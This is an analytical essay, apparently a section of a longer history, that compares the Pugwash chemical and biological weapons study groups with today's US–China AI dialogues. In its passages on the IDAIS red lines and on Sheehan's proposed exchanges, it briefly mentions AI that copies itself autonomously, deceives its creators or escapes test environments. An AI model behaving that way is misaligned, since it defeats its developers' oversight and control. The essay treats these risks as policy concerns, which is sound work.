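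The timing suggests that these changes decided whether there would be a treaty. The study group had been proposing ways to verify a treaty since 1974, and for a decade governments did little with them. The strongest case for the group's influence is that it helped governments agree on workable inspections once they wanted a treaty. Perry Robinson gives no evidence that the group changed Soviet policy, although Reutov sat on the steering committee.

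Industry's part is harder to judge. Companies that expected inspectors had good reason to want a say in the rules, and by the mid-1980s the American, Swiss and Japanese manufacturers' associations were in contact with the study group. Perry Robinson concedes that the industry might have joined the negotiations without Pugwash, but thinks it would have done so more slowly and with more discord. His view seems reasonable, since the first plant visits came seven years before serious talks began.

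In the late 1960s, officials in the leading Western countries often mocked the idea of a chemical weapons treaty. Twenty years later, it was normal policy. Perry Robinson gives Pugwash some of the credit for this change, which he calls perhaps its greatest achievement with governments. He may be right, but governments' views changed for many reasons, and he offers no way to separate the effect of Pugwash from the rest.

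### Perry Robinson's four functions

Perry Robinson counts 645 people from 46 countries who took part in Pugwash's work on CBW, or in related work, between August 1959 and March 1998. By his rough measure of hours spent, people from seven countries did more than half of it: the United States, Britain, Germany, Russia or the Soviet Union, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland, in that order. China is not among them. He thinks the work came to serve four functions, besides educating Pugwash's own members:

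- Contact: It brought well-informed outsiders together with people who worked on policy. He considers this probably the most valuable function and gives the meetings with Kissinger and Mulley as examples.
- Continuity: The study groups kept such contacts going from one year to the next.
- Policy research: Pugwash studied options that governments had neglected. This was the most onerous function, and it forced Pugwash to rely on institutes with more money, which its leaders rarely liked.
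- Communication: Pugwash tried to reach the wider public, but very cautiously, because during the Cold War people often portrayed solid research as propaganda.

Many organisations have performed one or more of these functions, but he thinks only Pugwash tried to sustain all four, and with some success. He still concludes only that it is "not unreasonable" to think that Pugwash and the stronger rules against CBW "are indeed connected". He says of the negotiators who filled the later workshops only that "it is hard to imagine that there was no influence at all".

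The evidence does not quite support his ranking. Both of his examples of contact come from the biological treaty, and there is little documentary evidence that Pugwash meetings changed a decision there. The chemical treaty provides better evidence for continuity and research. The thiodiglycol study and the plant visits left published results, and the group was already in place when governments needed it.

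### The failed biological protocol

After 1992 the group reorganized to work on implementing both treaties. It held one series of workshops in the Netherlands, with OPCW officials, and another in Geneva, with diplomats who were trying to strengthen the BWC. The first eight workshops drew 177 people from 37 countries.

BWC members started studying possible verification measures after their 1991 review conference. They began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995, but the talks collapsed in 2001. *Meeting the Challenges of Chemical and Biological Weapons* (2022) attributes the collapse to the United States, which withdrew its support because it doubted the system would work and worried about its cost. States have been split ever since on whether to try again. From 2002 they settled for regular meetings of experts and governments, and later for a small support unit.

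Pugwash brought diplomats and scientists together in Geneva throughout this period, much as it had during the chemical talks, but it could not keep the United States in the negotiations. This failure supports the view that the study groups could help governments that wanted an agreement but had little influence on a government that did not. The comparison with the chemical talks is imperfect, because biological laboratories are harder to check than chemical plants.

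The workshops continued for another decade. Pugwash (2014) counts the March 2007 workshop at Noordwijk, which the Dutch foreign ministry helped to fund, as the 52nd on CBW since 1964. Pugwash's *Noordwijk workshop on Chemical and Biological Weapons* (2011) describes a discussion of what the OPCW should do as it ran out of weapons to destroy. Checking weapons and the factories that had made them had taken up more than 80 per cent of its verification resources. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *33rd Workshop of the Pugwash Study Group* reports that 57 people, including Chinese, Russians and Iranians, met in Geneva in December 2011, just before a BWC review conference. Meselson, who had talked about inspections at Dubrovnik in 1963, was still on the steering committee. The workshops stopped within a few years.

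### The chemical treaty today and the revived working group

The CWC's 193 members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by 2023 (Rozei, *The Pugwash CBW Working Group & the CWC*, 2025). Undeclared weapons are the treaty's weak point. Syria joined in 2013, but inspectors found a large hidden cache there only after Bashar al-Assad fell. It included rockets of the type that killed civilians at Ghouta in 2013 (Global Issues, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). In August 2026 the OPCW verified that 42 of Assad's undeclared aerial bombs had been destroyed (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). Assassins have also used chemical weapons in Malaysia and Britain.

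Money is also short. Koblentz (2026) reports in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) calls for "restoring 241 industry inspections", so the OPCW has presumably been visiting fewer of the plants that the study group worked hard to open to inspectors.

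Pugwash relaunched its working group on CBW on 3 October 2025 with an online meeting of more than 75 people. Götz Neuneck, the chair of its council, described Pugwash as a network that lacks the money and staff of a powerful organisation and relies on trust among peers. The short history in Pugwash's report of the meeting goes from the SIPRI project to 1992 and omits the chemical group and its 25 meetings. Several participants wanted to prioritise verifying compliance with the BWC. They also proposed voluntary exercises, within one country or among a few, to try out measures under realistic conditions, much as the group at Karlovy Vary had in 1964.

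They had a new reason to hope because President Trump, in a speech to the United Nations that September, had called for a BWC verification system that would use AI. The United States had opposed verification for more than two decades. Russian officials expressed interest. But according to The Trench's *On suicide, riot control and ‘other peaceful purposes’ under the BTWC*, Trump spent less than two minutes on it and gave little detail. Participants at the Pugwash meeting asked how AI could pick out anything abnormal in an industry as varied as biotechnology.

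In August 2026 the Pugwash programme attended a meeting on one of the two treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), for the first time in a decade. It gave a briefing note in Geneva to BWC members, who had set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen the treaty. Pugwash's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2026) lists the note's proposals: permanent institutions, a verification system and a body to review new science. Its five authors come from Argentina, India, the United States, South Africa and Belgium. The members' working group is due to finish in December 2026, and a review conference will consider its recommendations in 2027.

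## US–China AI talks and the appeal to Pugwash, 2019–2026

Pugwash had stopped holding CBW workshops by the time American and Chinese experts began regular talks on AI. In October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing opened a Track II dialogue on AI and national security. Official talks came later and have been much less regular. Advocates of US–China talks on AI often cite Pugwash, but mostly for its nuclear work. Nobody in this debate appears to have examined the CBW study groups closely.

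### The unofficial talks

In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) count 14 rounds of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue by June 2026. Its participants are scholars and former officials. Each side has published research reports, including three on terminology.

The work on terminology is meant to keep the two governments from using "meaningful human control" to describe different degrees of machine autonomy. In September 2026 Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, one of the participants, urged them to agree on what the phrase means. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Neither government had publicly endorsed these ideas, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts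 propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

It is hard to tell whether the dialogue has influenced policy. Hass and Edelman, former American officials who take part, defend it in *From Geneva* (2026) as a place to explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". Deniability hides influence, much as the Pugwash ban on attribution did. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the principle that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, which is an obvious candidate for an idea that passed from the dialogue into policy. But Hass and Edelman do not claim credit for it, and Sun Chenghao of the Tsinghua center discusses it without crediting the dialogue.

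The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which began in 2023, bring together leading AI scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. In their 2024 Beijing statement, the participants proposed red lines, such as a ban on developing AI that can copy itself autonomously or deceive its creators. In Venice later that year, they called for an international body to bring together national AI safety authorities. They also wanted developers to show those authorities that their systems would not cross the red lines, and proposed funds for independent research on safety and verification. Gardels, who co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, reproduces its recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

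IDAIS is more like the early Pugwash conferences, which also sought agreed public statements, than the study groups. Its organiser, the Safe AI Forum, has been involved in more detailed research. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. However, they collected the documents in April 2024, and President Trump has since rescinded one of the most important American ones, an executive order.

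A third set of talks, between INHR, a non-governmental organisation, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), has covered the biological risks of AI, the subject closest to that of the CBW groups. The main account comes from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors and gave €115,000 for a session. A former American official who took part told the news site DefenseScoop that people like him could brief their old colleagues over a beer, and that he hoped the Chinese participants did the same. He described how ideas from the talks could reach governments but gave no example of a policy that changed.

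Founders Pledge describes one message that reached senior US officials through unofficial talks, though it did not concern AI. In 2020, some in the Chinese military apparently feared an imminent American attack in the South China Sea. A former official who was then at the US Defense Department told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials had raised this fear in unofficial talks. The department's leaders learned of it and called their Chinese counterparts to deny any such plan. The source is anonymous, but the account is specific, and it shows that unofficial talks can carry a warning to people who can act on it.

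### The official dialogue

The US and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Hass calls that meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived expecting different agendas. The next official talks took place more than two years later.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to try AI talks again. In September, officials held a first AI dialogue as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where the two governments agreed to establish a separate dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next round was scheduled for November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026).

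Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent outlined plans to share testing methods and create a direct way to warn of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This would extend the 2024 principle well beyond nuclear weapons. But his remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) do not cover how either side would check the other. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

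### What advocates say about Pugwash

In 2023 Anne-Marie Slaughter and Fadi Chehadé called in Project Syndicate for a new Pugwash movement to work out a framework for governing AI. Their article opened with the 1957 Pugwash meeting and its concern with nuclear weapons. They wanted scientists, philosophers and humanitarians from every continent to take part, so their proposal was much broader than US–China talks.

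Gardels goes further and credits Pugwash with influence on the "conventions on chemical and biological weapons". He names them at the end of a list of nuclear treaties and gives no evidence. Founders Pledge is more careful and ends its list of agreements that Pugwash may have influenced with "possibly the Biological Weapons Convention". It leaves out the Chemical Weapons Convention, although there is better evidence that Pugwash contributed to that treaty.

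Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, mention Pugwash in one sentence, as an example of scientists helping to reduce nuclear arms. They use nuclear policy as a proxy for policy on chemical and biological weapons, partly to keep a short paper focused. But their main example when they discuss objections is the BWC. They argue that verification proved politically impossible because so many governments and companies were involved, research capabilities had spread around the world, and most of the research also had peaceful uses. They expect military AI to be harder still. The CBW groups worked on these problems for decades, so using nuclear policy as a proxy leaves out the most relevant part of Pugwash's history.

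Founders Pledge has thought hardest about how unofficial talks could work. It suggests seven ways:

- exchanging information and building trust
- solving technical problems that busy governments neglect
- training experts who may later join governments
- preparing or supporting official talks
- keeping contacts alive when a new government loses interest
- drawing officials' attention to a neglected danger
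- carrying messages in a crisis

Founders Pledge considers the sixth the strongest. The CBW record better supports the second, technical problem-solving, as the thiodiglycol study shows, but Founders Pledge illustrates it with a nuclear example. Pugwash participants proposed sealed earthquake detectors as an alternative to sending inspectors to look for secret nuclear tests. Governments never used the detectors, but the idea helped to move stalled talks on a test ban.

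The precedent may matter less to Chinese advocates. In September 2026, Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua center, made a detailed case for talks in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), which cites IDAIS and other Track II dialogues but not Pugwash.

China played only a small part in the CBW work. Nobody from China signed the 1959 statement or sat on the biological group's steering committee, though Chinese participants attended the Geneva workshop in 2011.

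China also came up at Pugwash. In 1967 Antonín Šnejdárek, a Czech involved in both Pugwash and his country's intelligence service, told Kissinger that Moscow feared a rapprochement between Washington and Beijing. The historian Niall Ferguson thinks such contacts helped give Kissinger the idea for Nixon's opening to China. Founders Pledge retells the story but doubts that Pugwash was decisive, because the opportunity might have been obvious to any national security adviser.

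### How well the comparison holds

Pugwash has itself warned against taking the comparison too far. On 13 July 2026 it gathered 20 specialists in Rome, from fields including computer science, physics, law and industry. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), which reflects a range of views and not a formal position, concludes that arms control models hold useful lessons but "cannot be transferred directly to AI". The reasons are that AI is a general-purpose technology and that private companies do much of its development. The report recommends several layers of rules for particular uses of AI, since a single treaty would probably not be enough.

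The CBW record is more helpful here than the nuclear one. Chemicals, like AI, have many uses, so the CWC's ban depends on what a chemical is for. A rule that AI must never make the final decision to use nuclear weapons would likewise restrict a use rather than a technology. But it would be harder to check. Inspectors can sample a chemical, while Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable measurement can show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. The Rome participants thought that governments should agree on basic norms despite this difficulty. Governments did this with biological weapons in 1972, but the Soviet Union violated the agreement for years.

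The politics are also less favourable for AI talks. The study groups dealt with weapons that the Geneva Protocol already condemned, and American officials saw little use for the biological ones. Neither the American nor the Chinese government sees AI this way. When Bessent announced the agreement on human control, he also said that American companies needed to keep their technological lead.

The CBW groups were multinational because many countries could make the weapons. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has only two sides, like the private US–Soviet talks on nuclear arms. Founders Pledge defends this format, arguing that too many participants can prevent agreement and that other countries often follow the great powers. This argument is good for talks on nuclear command systems but weaker for talks on terrorists' and criminals' use of AI, which Xiao considers perhaps the most promising area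 for cooperation. Chinese companies already let anyone download models nearly as capable as the best American ones, so two governments could not control misuse by themselves, just as they could not with biological weapons.

Companies pose a different problem. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies, universities and specialist groups have much of the knowledge about advanced AI but governments have the power to act. The chemical group had some success with a similar gap when it persuaded firms to open their plants for trial visits. Those firms were mainly worried about losing trade secrets, whereas a limit on advanced AI could affect the main product on which AI companies compete. The Rome participants added that these companies influence which restraints seem realistic.

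The AI talks also lack a sponsor like Sweden, which paid for years of research through SIPRI. Founders Pledge estimates that a session usually costs $100,000 to $300,000, mostly for travel, hotels, meals and briefings, and does not list original research among the costs. The scientists at Venice recommended that research funds eventually receive the equivalent of a third of spending on AI research and development. Neutral ground would also help. Xiao says that Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet, and need online meetings or venues in third countries where taking part will not endanger their future travel.

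The last difference is speed. The biological group began eight years before the biological weapons treaty, and the chemical group began 19 years before the chemical weapons treaty. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that leading Chinese models trailed American ones by about 15 percent on benchmarks early in 2026 and by only 3 percent in October, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). If a study group took years to compare the two countries' systems, the models it described would no longer be in use. Hass says that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has advanced unevenly and that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing.

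### Would more contact have stopped the Soviet programme?

Founders Pledge suggests that more exchange between experts might "perhaps" have averted the huge Soviet biological weapons programme. It cites Ken Alibek, a defector from Biopreparat, who wrote that the Soviets took American defensive research at Fort Detrick as a sign of hidden offensive work. It argues that Soviet scientists might have believed Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was sincere if they had known the Americans better.

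More contact with American scientists might have weakened the suspicions that helped to sustain the Soviet programme, but it probably would not have prevented the expansion. Alibek's account of what people inside the programme believed may explain why it continued, but not why Soviet leaders expanded it. Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetics, and better information about Fort Detrick would not have given him that. Until 1971, an honest American scientist would also have been contradicting the false reports from the American double agent. The Soviet officials who toured former American weapons facilities in 1972 came away dissatisfied.

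The political scientist Matthew Evangelista found that centralised power in the Soviet Union sometimes helped scientists, because an idea that won over the general secretary could overcome opposition from the military. Founders Pledge thinks something similar could happen in Beijing, though it calls this a major uncertainty. But centralised power can help scientists with bad ideas as much as those with good ones, as Ovchinnikov's success showed.

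### The risks of talking

A former American policymaker told Founders Pledge that some dialogues are "stacked with collectors" from China's Ministry of State Security and other agencies. Founders Pledge replies that both sides expect this, and that an intelligence report may be the quickest way to get a reassuring message to a government. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that other former officials think official talks benefit the United States by giving Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. Neither argument helps much if a participant reveals something by mistake.

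Participants can also mislead each other. If one side exaggerates its capabilities, the other may race to catch up. Founders Pledge advises organisers to ask for evidence, debrief participants and compare what was said in different dialogues, though it admits that there is currently very little coordination between them. Talks can also leave a great deal undiscovered, as when years of Pugwash meetings did not reveal the full size of the Soviet biological weapons programme.

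Another danger is that safety research can make AI more capable. Founders Pledge gives the example of training models on human feedback, which can make them both safer and more useful. Organisers can declare some subjects off limits, but the useful ones are often sensitive. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, wants technical exchanges on how to test whether humans could lose control of a model, and how to build test environments that it cannot escape. Such exchanges could improve safety in both countries without a treaty, but they might also help a rival build better systems, much as Soviet weapons scientists learned from Rosebury's books.

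Another objection is that the evidence for unofficial talks may be biased, because advocates tend to cite successes and organisers have reason to exaggerate their own part in them. Founders Pledge acknowledges this, although it funds such talks. It cites a study of conflict mediation by Tobias Böhmelt, who found that official and unofficial efforts together were about 20 percentage points more effective than official efforts alone. Founders Pledge calls this weak evidence because organisers may choose easier disputes, and parties who want a settlement may invite more kinds of mediation. It also says that it has only partly validated its own account of how the talks work.

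### A narrower official channel

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren start from a different precedent, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the American and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea. They argue that the two governments can keep talking when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in taking part. They propose a standing official dialogue on AI in which the two governments would define types of incident, share information, agree how to notify each other, and review incidents afterwards. Industry representatives and technical officials would join its subgroups.

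This is closer to what the governments have agreed to do than a Pugwash study group is. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said at an event in October 2026 that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic. At the same event, Kyle Chan of Brookings said that official talks matter because they show Chinese participants that their leaders approve.

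Existing military channels are not entirely encouraging, however. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the spy balloon in February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to the United States until the top leaders have decided on a response, which can take days. After an AI-driven cyberattack, governments might have only minutes to respond. Even if someone answered, the two sides would need a way to tell a malfunction from an attack, and experts would have to work that out before the crisis.
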